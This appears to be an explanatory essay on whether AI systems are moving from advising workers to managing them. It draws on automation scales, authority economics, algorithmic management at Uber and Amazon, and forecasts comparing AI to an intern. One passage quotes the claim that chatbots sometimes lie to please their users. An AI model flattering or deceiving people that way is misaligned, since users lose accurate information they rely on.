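# When AI might move from assisting people to managing them

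## What separates advising people from managing them

People often compare artificial intelligence (AI) to a capable intern who works quickly and knows a great deal but needs someone to define the job. Some interns are eventually promoted and manage the people who used to check their work. Whether AI systems will make the same move, and how soon, depends on what they can do, what employers and the law allow them to do, and what workers will accept. These may change at different rates.

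Advisory AI recommends or carries out work, but a person decides what work to do. Managerial AI decides what people should do, and sets, assigns, checks or judges their work.

Most of the newer systems are built on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text of its own. In deep learning, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it, a training algorithm adjusts the strengths of a network's internal connections whenever the network makes mistakes on its examples, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand. A model by itself answers a prompt and stops, while an agent is an AI system that uses tools to take many steps toward a goal without a human prompt at each one. A chatbot can suggest a staff rota, but an agent with access to the scheduling program can also publish the rota, notice that an employee has not turned up, and message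 a replacement, if people have given it permission to do so.

### The functions of a manager

A manager sets goals, assigns work, draws up schedules, monitors progress, evaluates results, rewards good work, and hires and dismisses people. One person usually performs all these functions, but they are easy to separate. *Algorithms as work designers* (Parent-Rocheleau and Parker, 2021) reviewed the research on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, schedule, monitor, rate or discipline workers. The review, which predates ChatGPT, identified six functions that algorithms could already perform: monitoring, goal setting, performance management, scheduling, compensation and job termination.

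Employers have adopted software for some management functions more than for others. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a survey that asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries which of fifteen kinds of management software their firms had. In the four European countries, 69% had software that instructs workers, for example by allocating schedules or tasks, 67% had software that monitors them, and 35% had software that evaluates them. Across all six countries, 23% had a tool for rewarding good performance and 14% had one for sanctioning poor performance. In the United States, by contrast, adoption was around 90% for each of instruction, monitoring and evaluation. In Japan, only 40% of firms had any such tool.

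The OECD's figures include software that only collects data about workers, and many of the tools involve no AI. Desmarais (2025), in *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI*, cites the OECD's finding that about eight in ten European companies use an automated tool to manage employees, but reports that only a quarter of workplaces use algorithms or AI to make decisions that affect working life. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them is only a rough guide, but it is a good reason not to assume that a company using a tool has handed decisions over to it.

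The same tool can also advise one person and manage another. A program that drafts next week's shifts for a supervisor to approve is advising the supervisor. The worker who receives the shifts has to turn up either way, and cannot tell whether the supervisor changed anything. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers said such tools had improved their decisions, which they attributed to more information, speed and autonomy. These are self-reports, and they don't show how much of each decision the managers still made themselves.

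### Who directs whom

"AI management" can mean people managing AI, AI managing AI, or AI managing people. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) sorts delegation by who assigns the task and who receives it. An engineer who gives a coding job to an agent is managing AI. A manager agent is one that breaks a goal into tasks, assigns them and follows up on them. It manages AI when it assigns tasks to other agents, and people when it assigns them to employees. Software for ride-hailing and warehouses already manages people in a narrow way. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, judge that such systems often undermine workers' welfare.

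Tomašev and colleagues argue that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as dividing up the work. Success at AI managing AI is therefore only partial evidence about AI managing people. Breaking down a goal and following up on progress take much the same skill in both cases, but a sub-agent has no contract, family commitments or union, and it will usually do what it is told. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the phrase "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without deliberating. They worry that today's agents have a very wide one, so that a small misunderstanding at the top of a chain of agents is passed all the way down.

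Long chains of agents also matter for the person at the top. Organisation researchers use "span of control" for the number of subordinates one manager can handle. Tomašev and colleagues argue that it is crucial to establish how many AI agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. Someone who directs three agents can probably read what they produce, but someone who directs three hundred may be approving work without reading it, and so managing the agents only in name.

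### Ten levels of automation

Engineers have had a scale for the step from advice to action since 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank published *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They were studying the remote control of underwater vehicles and wanted some of the benefits of automation without a fully autonomous machine, which nobody then knew how to build. The table paraphrases the condensed version of their scale that later researchers use.

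| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing among those few and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Taking the suggestion or not, and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approving or refusing |
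| 6 | Acts unless the person objects within a limited time | A veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learning of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | Whatever the computer passes on |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |

Advice ends between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, the system acts only after a person approves, while from level 6 onward it acts unless a person objects. A system that sends out each rota at six o'clock unless the supervisor objects is at level 6, even if the supervisor reads every rota.

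The line is useful but not enough, and *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) explains why. Sheridan and Verplank wrote their levels for "a single elemental decisive step", and other researchers later applied them to whole jobs. The order of the levels is also doubtful. At level 3 the computer only narrows the choice, but if the person has no other way to find out what the options were, the computer may have most of the power over the decision. The scale also does not measure whether a computer directs people. A pump controller at level 10 manages nobody, while a level 4 program that suggests which of forty employees to dismiss is close to managing all of them if its suggestions are always followed.

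### Formal and real authority

Economists have a more exact account of how control can shift while the power to sign off stays in place. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. In their everyday example, a company's shareholders have little control over the board, the board follows the top executives, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

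Their model has a boss and a subordinate. (Economists say "principal" and "agent", but "agent" here keeps its AI meaning.) There are several possible projects, and they all look alike until somebody investigates. By putting in effort, the boss learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. The boss has the formal authority throughout, and there are three ways things can go:

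- With probability *E* the boss is informed, and picks the project the boss likes best, whatever the subordinate proposed.
- With probability (1 − *E*)*e* the boss is uninformed and the subordinate is informed. The boss approves the subordinate's proposal, so the subordinate has real authority.
- With probability (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*) neither knows anything, and no project goes ahead.

Suppose first that the boss investigates a lot and the subordinate is average, and then that the boss has too much to do and the subordinate is excellent.

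| | *E* | *e* | Boss's choice decides | Subordinate's proposal decides | No project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive boss | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Stretched boss | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The subordinate in these rows could be an AI system. In the first row, the person's own choice prevails three times as often as the system's proposal. In the second, the system's proposal prevails in about eight of every nine decisions made. Job titles and sign-off procedures are the same in both rows.

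The two probabilities are also linked. In the simplest version of the model, the boss gains *B* from the project the boss likes best and nothing from any other, and α is the chance that the subordinate likes the same one best. An informed boss gets *B* and an uninformed boss gets α*eB* on average, so being informed is worth (1 − α*e*)*B*. With α at 0.8, that is 0.6*B* when *e* is 0.5 and 0.28*B* when *e* is 0.9. The better the subordinate, the less the boss gains by checking, so a sensible boss checks less. Control can therefore drift to a good AI system even if nobody is lazy or deceived.

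Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency both lead a boss to check subordinates' proposals less. Each extra subordinate makes it harder to check the others. When delay costs money and the boss can't start investigating until a proposal arrives, a short deadline allows only a cursory look. If the subordinate's interests are close enough to the boss's (a high α), the boss approves the proposal without looking at all.

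In the original model, a boss who interferes less gives the subordinate more reason to show initiative. This half of the model applies poorly to software, because a program needs no such encouragement, though the people working beside it do. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) models a firm that divides decisions between an AI system and a worker. The firm may keep a decision with the worker even where the AI performs better, because handing it over would weaken the worker's incentive to invest in judgment. The paper found only nine direct pieces of evidence on how workplaces allocate authority in this way, so evidence for the theory is still limited.

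The calculation also rests on assumptions that a real office may not meet. It assumes that people know either everything or nothing about the projects, whereas most managers know something in between. It assumes that at least one project is bad enough that someone who knows nothing would rather do nothing than pick at random. And it assumes that an uninformed boss prefers the subordinate's proposal to no project at all. The result depends heavily on this last assumption. Aghion and Tirole point out that if a plausible-looking project could lose money, and the subordinate can prove which one it is, the boss can withhold approval until the subordinate has ruled that project out. A manager who insists on evidence can therefore keep some control without knowing the answer, provided the manager can check the evidence.

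The subordinate in the model also has preferences, and a consistent tilt in an AI system's recommendations has the same effect, whether or not the system wants anything. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, looked for such tilts by comparing an openly available AI model before and after alignment training, in which the developer tunes a model toward values such as safety and honesty. Across 20 invented business dilemmas with two options each, the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change. Training also changed which stakeholders the AI put first. A firm that buys such a system can rewrite its instructions but cannot redo the training, so the vendor partly sets the value of α. Park concludes that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.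 The experiments show that the tilt exists, but not that managers in real firms give way to it.

In the model, a boss who approves proposals unread is behaving reasonably, but people also do this by mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the tendency to trust AI output without enough scrutiny "automation bias." Where people have that habit, real authority will move to the software even when checking would have been worthwhile.

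### Four tests of whether AI has become managerial

To tell whether an AI system is advising people or managing them, one can observe who initiates the work, how often people override the system, whether workers can refuse, and who is accountable for the result. An organisation chart will not show the difference because it records only formal authority.

Initiation is the easiest to check, because logs usually record what came first. A system is advising when it answers a supervisor's question about tomorrow's staffing, but it has begun to manage if it spots a gap unprompted and tells someone to come in. The ten levels don't capture this difference because, as Johnson and colleagues note, they are based on the assumption that the human starts the activity and monitors it.

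The override rate is the share of an AI system's recommendations that people change or reject. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often bosses overrule subordinates. In their model, a boss overrules a proposal when the boss is informed (probability *E*) and the two prefer different options (probability 1 − α), so the expected override rate is *E*(1 − α). With α at 0.8, the attentive boss overrules 12% of proposals and the stretched boss 2%. But a 2% rate could equally come from an attentive boss whose subordinate shares the boss's preferences in about 97 cases out of 100. Aghion and Tirole also warn that subordinates do not propose what they know will be rejected. Similarly, people might rarely override software tuned on a manager's past approvals, even though the manager's preferences still determined the decisions.

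A low override rate therefore means little unless we know whether the person could have rejected the AI's recommendations. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats human approval as substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or escalate it. Adding explanations or confidence scores does not meet this standard by itself, since these have not reliably improved how well people and AI perform together.

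Another test is whether the worker can refuse. Aghion and Tirole cite the economist Herbert Simon, who in 1951 defined a boss as having authority when the worker lets the boss choose what the worker does, within an "area of acceptance". A suggested task that a worker can decline without penalty is advice, whatever label it has in the software. If declining leads to fewer shifts or a lower rating, the suggestion is an order. This test can give a different result from the override rate, because a supervisor might change a third of the system's assignments while the workers who receive them can't refuse any.

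Answering for the result is the hardest of the four to assess, because a human name on a decision does not prove that a human made it. In the OECD survey, unclear accountability for wrong decisions was the concern managers raised most often, at 28%. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* describes a worse case, in which it is clear who is accountable, but that person could not meaningfully control the outcome. It therefore matters whether the person who answers for a decision had the time and information to decide otherwise. Aghion and Tirole reported in 1997 that a growing number of legal specialists wanted liability to follow real authority, so that a director who oversees few activities would be more exposed than one who oversees many. By the same reasoning, someone who signs off for three AI agents would be more answerable than someone who signs off for three hundred, and the rest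 of the blame would presumably fall on whoever decided that one person could supervise three hundred.

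## Machine managers before language models, from 1958 to 2022

Forecasts of machine managers are nearly as old as office computers. In the mid-1950s, *Automatic Management*, an article in the journal *Management Science*, predicted that scientific research would make management "increasingly automatic". Computers took over much office work in the following decades. But drivers and warehouse staff were the first to take orders from software in large numbers, while the early forecasters were mostly thinking about executives.

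### What Leavitt, Whisler and Simon predicted

Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler published the best-known early forecast, *Management in the 1980's*, in the *Harvard Business Review* in late 1958. They used a new phrase, "information technology", for the combination of fast computers, mathematical methods of decision-making, and programs that would imitate higher-order thinking. Half a century earlier, Frederick Taylor's "scientific management" had taken the planning of work away from factory workers and given it to specialists. Leavitt and Whisler expected information technology to do the same to middle managers.

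Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1993), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers*, set out the reasoning that Leavitt, Whisler and several later writers shared. Middle managers mostly carried information between the top of a company and its operations. If a computer could carry it instead, top managers could bypass them in both directions and make more decisions themselves. Most of the remaining middle managers' jobs would become routine, while a few managers would rise to the top, leaving the company shaped like an hourglass. In this forecast, the computer lets a few executives control what used to need many managers, but it doesn't manage anyone itself.

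Herbert Simon, a founder of AI whose 1951 account of authority rested on a worker's "area of acceptance", went further in a 1960 essay called "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes the essay at length. Simon predicted that in "much less than twenty-five years" (so before 1985) people would have the technical capability to substitute machines for every human function in organisations. He thought programs would match the brain's problem-solving within about ten years, but that replacing human eyes, hands and legs would take much longer.

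Simon expected machines to reach managers' work, and he based this on a distinction he developed in another 1960 book, *The New Science of Management Decision*. A *programmed* decision, such as reordering office supplies, is repetitive and has a definite procedure. A *nonprogrammed* decision, such as whether a company should enter a new country, is novel, unstructured and important. Simon treated these as two ends of a scale. Computers and operations research (the mathematics of planning and scheduling) were already taking over decisions at the programmed end. For the other end, he counted on heuristic programs, which use rules of thumb to narrow a huge number of options to a few worth examining. On this view, any decision could eventually be automated, because it counts as nonprogrammed only until somebody finds a procedure for it.

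Simon did not conclude that machines would replace managers. He argued from comparative advantage, the economic principle that a job should go to whoever gives up least by doing it, even if somebody else would do it better. He supposed that computers were a hundred times faster than executives at investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, with the same quality. If an executive can do one of either in an hour, a computer can make a hundred investment decisions or settle ten grievances in that time. The computer therefore gives up ten decisions for each grievance it settles, while the executive gives up one. The firm gets more done if the computer makes the investment decisions and the executive handles the grievances, even though the computer is faster at both.

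The argument depends on computer time being scarce. If an executive's hour costs *w* and a computer's hour costs *c*, a grievance costs *w* when the executive handles it and *c*/10 when the computer does, so the computer is cheaper once *c* falls below 10*w*. In 1960 an hour on a large computer probably cost more than that, so Simon's conclusion was reasonable. Executives have much less protection when computing is cheap and a firm can buy as much of it as it wants.

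Like Simon, RAND's *What have computers to do with management?* (1959) treated this as a question of cost. It argued that as people solved the technical problems of programming, the choice between a person and a computer would depend less on feasibility and more on the economic and other consequences. Forecasters of the time therefore already distinguished what a machine could do from what a firm would want it to do. They were badly wrong about when machines would become capable, and they said little about when firms would want to use them.

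### What happened to the managers

Leavitt reviewed his forecast eight years later, in a 1966 paper with Klahr, *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*. They judged that computers had replaced many routine jobs at the lower levels of organisations but had hardly affected top managers. Leavitt had expected middle management to shrink, but "certainly middle line managers have not been swept away." Klahr and Leavitt thought that business computing had been on a plateau for several years, and they pointed out, a little defensively by their own account, that 1966 was not yet 1986. They also quoted a 1958 article in which Simon and Allen Newell had announced that computers were about to reach "the very core of managerial activity", and they made much the same prediction themselves.

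By the end of the 1980s, researchers had plenty of data but could not agree on what it showed. Pinsonneault and Kraemer reviewed three decades of studies and found that computers had reduced the number of middle managers in some cases and increased it in others. Whisler's own study of 19 insurance companies, published in 1970, found that computers had removed levels of management and centralised decisions. A 1964 study of a shoe manufacturer found that new computer systems had cut clerical staff by 17% and increased managerial staff by more than 22%. Research on 110 manufacturing companies in New Jersey also found more managers and more levels of hierarchy.

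A study of 53 US state employment agencies suggested how computers could add to managers' work. The computers took over routine tasks from the lowest managers. Managers one level up noticed that these people had spare time and handed down some of their own duties. This freed time at their level too, and the pattern repeated up to the top, so middle managers did less paperwork and made more decisions.

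Pinsonneault and Kraemer argue that the contradiction arose because the outcome depended on who was in charge. Top managers who controlled both the computers and the organisation's other decisions tended to use computers to cut middle management, while middle managers who had control used them to increase their own numbers. This is plausible, but the support for it is thin. Pinsonneault and Kraemer offered one case study as preliminary evidence, and only one of the studies that found a decrease had defined "middle manager". If they are right, the same technology can produce opposite results in two companies, and its capability alone isn't enough to predict the result.

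The wave of job cuts in the 1980s didn't settle the matter either. *Middle Management Downsizing* says that nearly all of the thousand largest US companies reported having downsized since the early 1980s. Pinsonneault and Kraemer cite a 1988 estimate that information technology had already eliminated about two million middle-management jobs in the US, and a forecast that year by the management writer Peter Drucker that more than 60% of such jobs would go within a decade. But companies were also facing recession and foreign competition, and would have looked for people to cut in any case.

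In the long run the number of managers went up. Data USA's *Management occupations* shows the US total rising 34%, from 13.1 million in 2014 to 17.5 million in 2024, while total US employment grew by roughly a tenth. The category includes chief executives as well as the middle managers Leavitt and Whisler had in mind, so the total could hide a fall in middle management. Becker's Hospital Review's *Big companies shrink manager, executive ranks* cites a *Wall Street Journal* analysis in which US public companies had cut their middle managers by about 6% since the end of 2021. It's hard to attribute that fall to AI, because the period starts almost a year before the release of ChatGPT and the number of senior executives also fell by nearly 5%.

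Langlois judged in 2002 that Simon's essay had held up remarkably well. That seems right about the division of labour, since machines took over well-defined tasks and people concentrated in work that needs judgment and flexibility. But Langlois was too generous about Simon's forecast for 1985, when no company could have replaced all its staff with machines at any price. Langlois himself wrote that machines in 2002 were still far from matching human perception and movement.

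### How software came to direct drivers

Klahr and Leavitt had also listed the ways people and machines might work together. In one, the machine processes the information and the person supplies the eyes, hands and muscles. Their example was a computer telling a farmer when to sow and reap. They spent little time on this arrangement, but half a century later millions of people worked this way.

Ride-hailing companies built their business on management by software. Uber carried its first passengers in 2010. In a 2021 ruling on whether Uber's London drivers were legally workers, the UK Supreme Court described in detail how the app worked there. The facts in the ruling date from around 2016, and Uber has since changed some of the rules.

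1. **Assigning.** A passenger asks for a ride, and the software finds the nearest available driver. The driver sees the passenger's first name and rating and has ten seconds to accept. After that the request goes to the next driver. The driver learns the destination only on picking the passenger up.
2. **Pricing.** The software works out the fare from time and distance, and raises it in areas where demand is high. The driver may charge less than this but not more.
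3. **Enforcing.** The software tracks how many requests each driver declines or cancels. A driver who falls below the level Uber has set receives a series of warnings, and then the app logs the driver out for ten minutes.
4. **Rating and deactivating.** Passengers score each trip from one to five. If a driver has done at least 200 trips and averages below 4.4, Uber begins a series of "quality interventions". If the score doesn't recover, Uber deactivates the account, and the driver can no longer work.

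Each request looks like an offer because a driver can let it pass. But in the third step, a driver who keeps refusing gets locked out, so after a certain number of refusals the offers become instructions. Nobody at Uber has to give an order for this to happen, because people at the company set the rules and thresholds once for every driver in the city. Passengers supplied the evaluations for free.

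Lee, Kusbit, Metsky and colleagues (2015), in *Working with Machines*, named this kind of control "algorithmic management" after interviewing 21 Uber and Lyft drivers. Some drivers switched the app off when passing through areas where they did not want passengers, so that they could avoid requests without declining them. An override rate computed from the app's records would not include these refusals.

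### Warnings without a supervisor in the warehouse

Warehouse software directs people more closely. Workers who pick or pack goods carry or stand beside a scanner that shows the next item and where to find it. Each scan confirms the job and records the time, so the software can compute each worker's rate, such as items per hour, and detect gaps between scans, which Amazon calls "time off task". It compares both with a target. To send automatic warnings, a company then needs to add little more than a threshold and a standard letter.

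In 2019, Colin Lecher of the technology site the Verge obtained documents from a labour dispute at Amazon's Baltimore warehouse. In one of them, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system tracks each worker's productivity and "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" without input from supervisors. Between August 2017 and September 2018, Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers there for low productivity, more than a tenth of the warehouse's roughly 2,500 employees.

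Amazon told reporters that supervisors could override the process, and denied that it dismissed anyone through an automatic system. That could be true even if the software wrote every termination notice. A manager might review each case and cancel the unfair notices, or might only hand over the letter. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the manager has formal authority in both cases but real authority only in the first. Amazon did not publish how many notices supervisors cancelled, which would be the most useful number for telling these cases apart. The documents do establish that the software started the disciplinary process by itself, and that in Baltimore the process regularly ended in dismissal.

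Human supervisors seem to have been less involved in Amazon Flex, a service in which people deliver parcels in their own cars. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that drivers had received automated emails ending their contracts, some for late deliveries that the drivers blamed on locked apartment buildings or long queues at the depot. Former Amazon managers told Bloomberg that the company had expected the software to make mistakes, and had decided that accepting them was cheaper than paying people to investigate, as long as it could easily replace the drivers. Amazon denied that drivers were treated unfairly. If the former managers are right, Amazon was willing to use software that sometimes misjudged drivers because the mistakes cost the company little.

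### Scoring the "robo-boss" forecast

In October 2015, while these systems were spreading, the technology research firm Gartner (2015) predicted that by 2018 software it called "robo-bosses" would supervise more than 3 million workers worldwide. Gartner reasoned that supervision increasingly meant measuring workers' output and customers' opinions of them, and that machines could process these measurements faster than people. A few months earlier, it had predicted more broadly that companies would rely on smart machines for more and more significant decisions over the next five years, but added that people could choose to remain in control.

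The rival firm HfS responded furiously in *Why is Gartner spewing such irresponsible and unsubstantiated data about "robobosses"?*, written little more than a year before the deadline. Its chief analyst said HfS was following every deployment in the industry and had found no employees working under bots. He argued that companies change slowly, preferring to run pilots first and then getting stuck connecting new tools to old systems. Yet the same article estimates that a million or more people in the UK alone were probably already working under "extreme monitoring", with computers timing them and giving them tasks. It mentions warehouse pickers, fast-food cooks, call-centre agents and delivery drivers, and raises the question of when such software becomes a robo-boss.

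Whether Gartner was right depends on the answer to that question. In the prospectus for its 2019 share offering, Uber reported 3.9 million drivers, including couriers, at the end of 2018. It had about 22,000 employees, or one for every 175 drivers, and most of those employees did not supervise drivers.

| What counts as having a robo-boss | Evidence for the end of 2018 | Was the forecast right? |
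|---|---|---|
| Software assigns a person's work, and ratings can end it | 3.9 million people on Uber alone | Yes |
| The same, but only for a company's own employees | Uber treated its drivers as contractors, and nobody has a good worldwide count for warehouses and call centres | Unclear |
| Software has replaced a human manager | A few disputed cases, nowhere near 3 million people | No |

The first reading fits Gartner's reasoning best, since output and customer ratings are what a ride-hailing app measures. But that reading also made the forecast very easy to meet. The UK has about 1% of the world's workers. If a million of them already took tasks from computers in 2016, the worldwide total had very probably passed 3 million before the deadline, and perhaps before Gartner made the prediction. On the hardest reading, Gartner was wrong, and HfS was right to complain that change inside companies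 was slow. The app did not replace a human boss for most Uber drivers, because Uber had never employed one for them.

Forecasters had run into this problem before. In *Will Management Be Automated By 1975*, Rader (1968), who worked at General Electric, agreed that it would be if this meant systematic planning, investment in the latest machines, or more advanced mathematics. Rader was much less willing to agree if it meant that a company could make all its decisions in advance and that people were no longer its most important part. A forecast about machine managers that doesn't define "manager" teaches us very little by coming true, because almost any outcome would fit it.

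### How often people overrode the software

Sun, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, measured how often workers followed such instructions. They studied packers in warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, where an algorithm tells workers which box to use and how to arrange the items in it. The packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes they had information that the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. At other times the prescribed arrangement was too fiddly, so they used a bigger box.

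Sun and colleagues then trained a model to predict which packages workers would probably move to a larger box, and changed the algorithm to adjust its instructions for those packages in advance. In a large field experiment, they randomly assigned orders to the old or the new version. Among the packages the model had singled out, the share that workers switched to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

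So the packers obeyed more often because their habits had partly reshaped the software, bringing its instructions closer to what they would have done anyway. Anyone who looked only at the falling override rate might wrongly conclude that the software had gained control over them.

*When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (Kawaguchi, 2021) tested a similar idea with software that only gave advice. Workers at a drinks vending machine business chose which products to stock, and an algorithm recommended an assortment. They were more willing to follow the recommendations when the algorithm took their own sales forecasts into account.

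*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites both experiments as evidence that workers often resist algorithms and so reduce the algorithms' value to the firm. That may be a fair summary of the vending machines and the oversized boxes, but it is less fair to the packers who had spotted a better way to fill the box, since the firm gained from their disobedience. The paper also mentions research on retail pricing, in which managers sometimes rejected recommendations that would have raised revenue because they did not trust the tool. Those managers had the right to refuse. Packers could pick a larger box but couldn't decline the order, so the 5.8% override rate covers only how they packed it, not whether they had to.

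### Why narrow, measurable work went first

How quickly software went from advising people to instructing them depended mostly on whether the company already had managers. In ordinary firms the change was slow. Computers had been scheduling production since the 1950s, and six decades later HfS still found companies running pilots. Uber's app assigned rides to drivers from the start, with no advisory stage, and went from a single city to 3.9 million people in about eight years. Uber had never given ride assignments to dispatchers, so it did not have to persuade anyone to give them up. A new company can skip the slow transition, at least in a business where the work suits software.

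Klahr and Leavitt's 1966 account explains a good deal about which work that is, using the example of a large manufacturer's payroll. Payroll recurs regularly and takes too many sums for one person, so even before computers the company would have broken it into fixed steps with a small hierarchy to supervise them. A program can then replace the whole structure, including the supervisors. One part of it, called the executive program, starts and stops the other routines, checks for errors, allocates computing time and combines the results. This is close to what a manager agent does today, except that the routines below the executive program only did arithmetic. Decisions such as whether to build another factory stayed with people, because nobody had broken them into steps.

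Companies can also change the work until software can handle it. Simon wrote that a designer facing an unpredictable environment can either build a flexible machine or simplify the environment. Langlois gives the example of railways, where companies laid tracks because a locomotive can't cross rough country as a person can. Barcodes and numbered shelves simplify a warehouse for software in the same way, as do digital maps, fixed fares and a five-point driver score in ride-hailing. The score is a crude measure of how well somebody drives, but it turns a judgment that used to need an experienced supervisor into a number that software can compare with a cutoff of 4.4.

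Short tasks also help. A packer finishes a box in minutes and a driver finishes a trip in perhaps half an hour, so the software soon gets feedback on whether its instruction worked, and one bad instruction does little harm. The head of a research group may wait a year to find out whether a project was worth assigning. As the Flex case suggests, a firm that can easily replace its workers loses little by misjudging one of them, however much the mistake harms the worker. Laws that make unfair dismissal expensive would increase the firm's loss.

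People still handled the exceptions. Langlois describes them as buffers between an unpredictable world and a system that requires inputs in the expected form. A warehouse supervisor in 2019 still dealt with the jammed conveyor and the new employee who had hurt a wrist, even if software had already calculated everyone's rate. Some years later, the OECD's survey of managers found that many firms had software that instructed workers, but few had a tool for sanctioning poor performance. Software can fill next week's shifts from a table of names and hours, but someone usually has to find out why a worker had a slow week before deciding whether it deserves a warning.

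## The comparison of AI to an intern, and what it predicts

Warehouse and ride-hailing software had directed people for years, but hardly anyone thought of it as a junior colleague. People compared chatbots to one because they could loosely describe a piece of office work in plain English and get a draft back. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, popularised the comparison in May 2023 with an essay called *On-boarding your AI Intern*. He wrote that billions of people had just got free interns that worked extremely fast and sometimes lied to please them, though he called this a "very loose analogy" in a footnote.

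Mollick meant the comparison to an intern as advice on using a chatbot. He suggested that people sort their tasks into four groups: those they keep for themselves, those they delegate and then check, those they do jointly with AI, and those they leave to AI unchecked. He expected the last group to be very small "for now", but he admitted to running Python programs that AI had written for him even though he didn't know Python. He also told readers that they would never use a worse AI than their current one, so tasks would presumably move from group to group. This is as close as the essay comes to a forecast. It gives no date and does not extend to AI managing people, since an AI system can do a task unchecked without directing anyone.

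### Why Mollick and others moved on from "intern"

By September 2024 the usability expert Jakob Nielsen thought the comparison to an intern had suited early 2023 but had become limiting. He proposed thinking of AI as a coworker, teacher or coach, depending on the task (Nielsen 2024). A coach criticises a person's work, and evaluating work is also part of a manager's job. But the user asks for the AI's criticism and can ignore it, so it is still advice.

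Mollick came to a similar view that November. In *Getting started with AI*, he wrote that the best models were probably much better than any intern, but also weirder, and that the comparison led people to use them in very constrained ways. He cited research on medical diagnosis in which doctors with GPT-4 did no better than doctors without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone. Some doctors overruled it when it was right, and many used it like a search engine instead of giving it the whole case. He compared AI instead to an "infinitely patient new coworker who forgets everything you tell them each new conversation". By September 2025, in *On Working with Wizards*, he thought people were becoming less like AI's partners and more like its audience.

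People still compare AI to an intern. Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, list "intern" as one of five ways people think of agents, along with tool, service provider, teammate and expert. They argue that the same system can be an expert on a large dataset and an intern in an unfamiliar situation. That seems right, but it means "intern" describes how closely somebody supervises a piece of work, not a stage that a technology passes through once.

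### Versions in which the AI is promoted

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, treated such comparisons as stages. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he compared GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-schooler. He expected another jump of the same size by the end of 2027, which he thought would probably produce a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company, learns its ways like a new employee, messages colleagues and spends weeks completing a big project. Somebody would still give this worker its projects, but Aschenbrenner also expected such systems to be able to do basically any job that people can do remotely, which would include a good deal of management.

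He called the school comparison "highly imperfect". GPT-2 could write whole paragraphs, which no preschooler can do, but by his own account it could barely count to five, as many preschoolers can. The grades mostly reflect what impressed people at the time. A critique on the legal site Lawfare called the comparison of GPT-4 to a bright high-schooler the forecast's first "leap of faith". *Retrospective Book Review* (2025) checked the predictions after a year and found that AI had outpaced college graduates on homework and exams, while agents given tasks on the open internet mostly failed. A single school grade could not have captured that difference, though agents have become much better since then.

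OpenAI's own ladder, which it showed to employees in July 2024, ends higher up. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the wording of its five levels:

1. Chatbots, "AI with conversational language"
2. Reasoners, "human-level problem-solving"
3. Agents, "systems that can take actions"
4. Innovators, "AI that can aid in invention"
5. Organizations, "AI that can do the work of an organization"

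OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company was at level 1 and "on the cusp" of level 2. Metz and Ghaffary (2024), who reported the story for Bloomberg, wrote that a level 3 agent could spend several days acting on a user's behalf and that OpenAI considered the scheme a work in progress.

A level 5 system need not manage any people, because it could assign and check all of an organisation's tasks among its own agents. The levels also don't specify who is in charge. Axios pointed out that none of them mentions AI acting on its own initiative without human direction. OpenAI's levels measure what a system can do, unlike Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation, which measure how much of a decision is left to the person. A company could therefore have a level 5 system and still require a person to approve everything it did.

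Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the intern comparison at a conference in June 2025. He said AI was "like an intern that can work for a couple of hours" and "at some point" would be like an experienced software engineer who can work for a couple of days. Fore (2025), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI is ready for entry-level jobs*, presented the second step as coming soon, but the sentence quoted there gives no date. Altman also predicted a move from intern to engineer, and engineers don't necessarily manage anyone.

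At the same event, Altman said that people now talked about assigning work to a group of agents, judging its quality and giving feedback, much as they would with "still relatively junior employees", according to Capacity's *OpenAI CEO* (2025). In this description, the person becomes a manager while the AI stays junior. OpenAI later set a target of building an "automated research intern", which also gives the AI a junior title.

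### How an AI system differs from an intern

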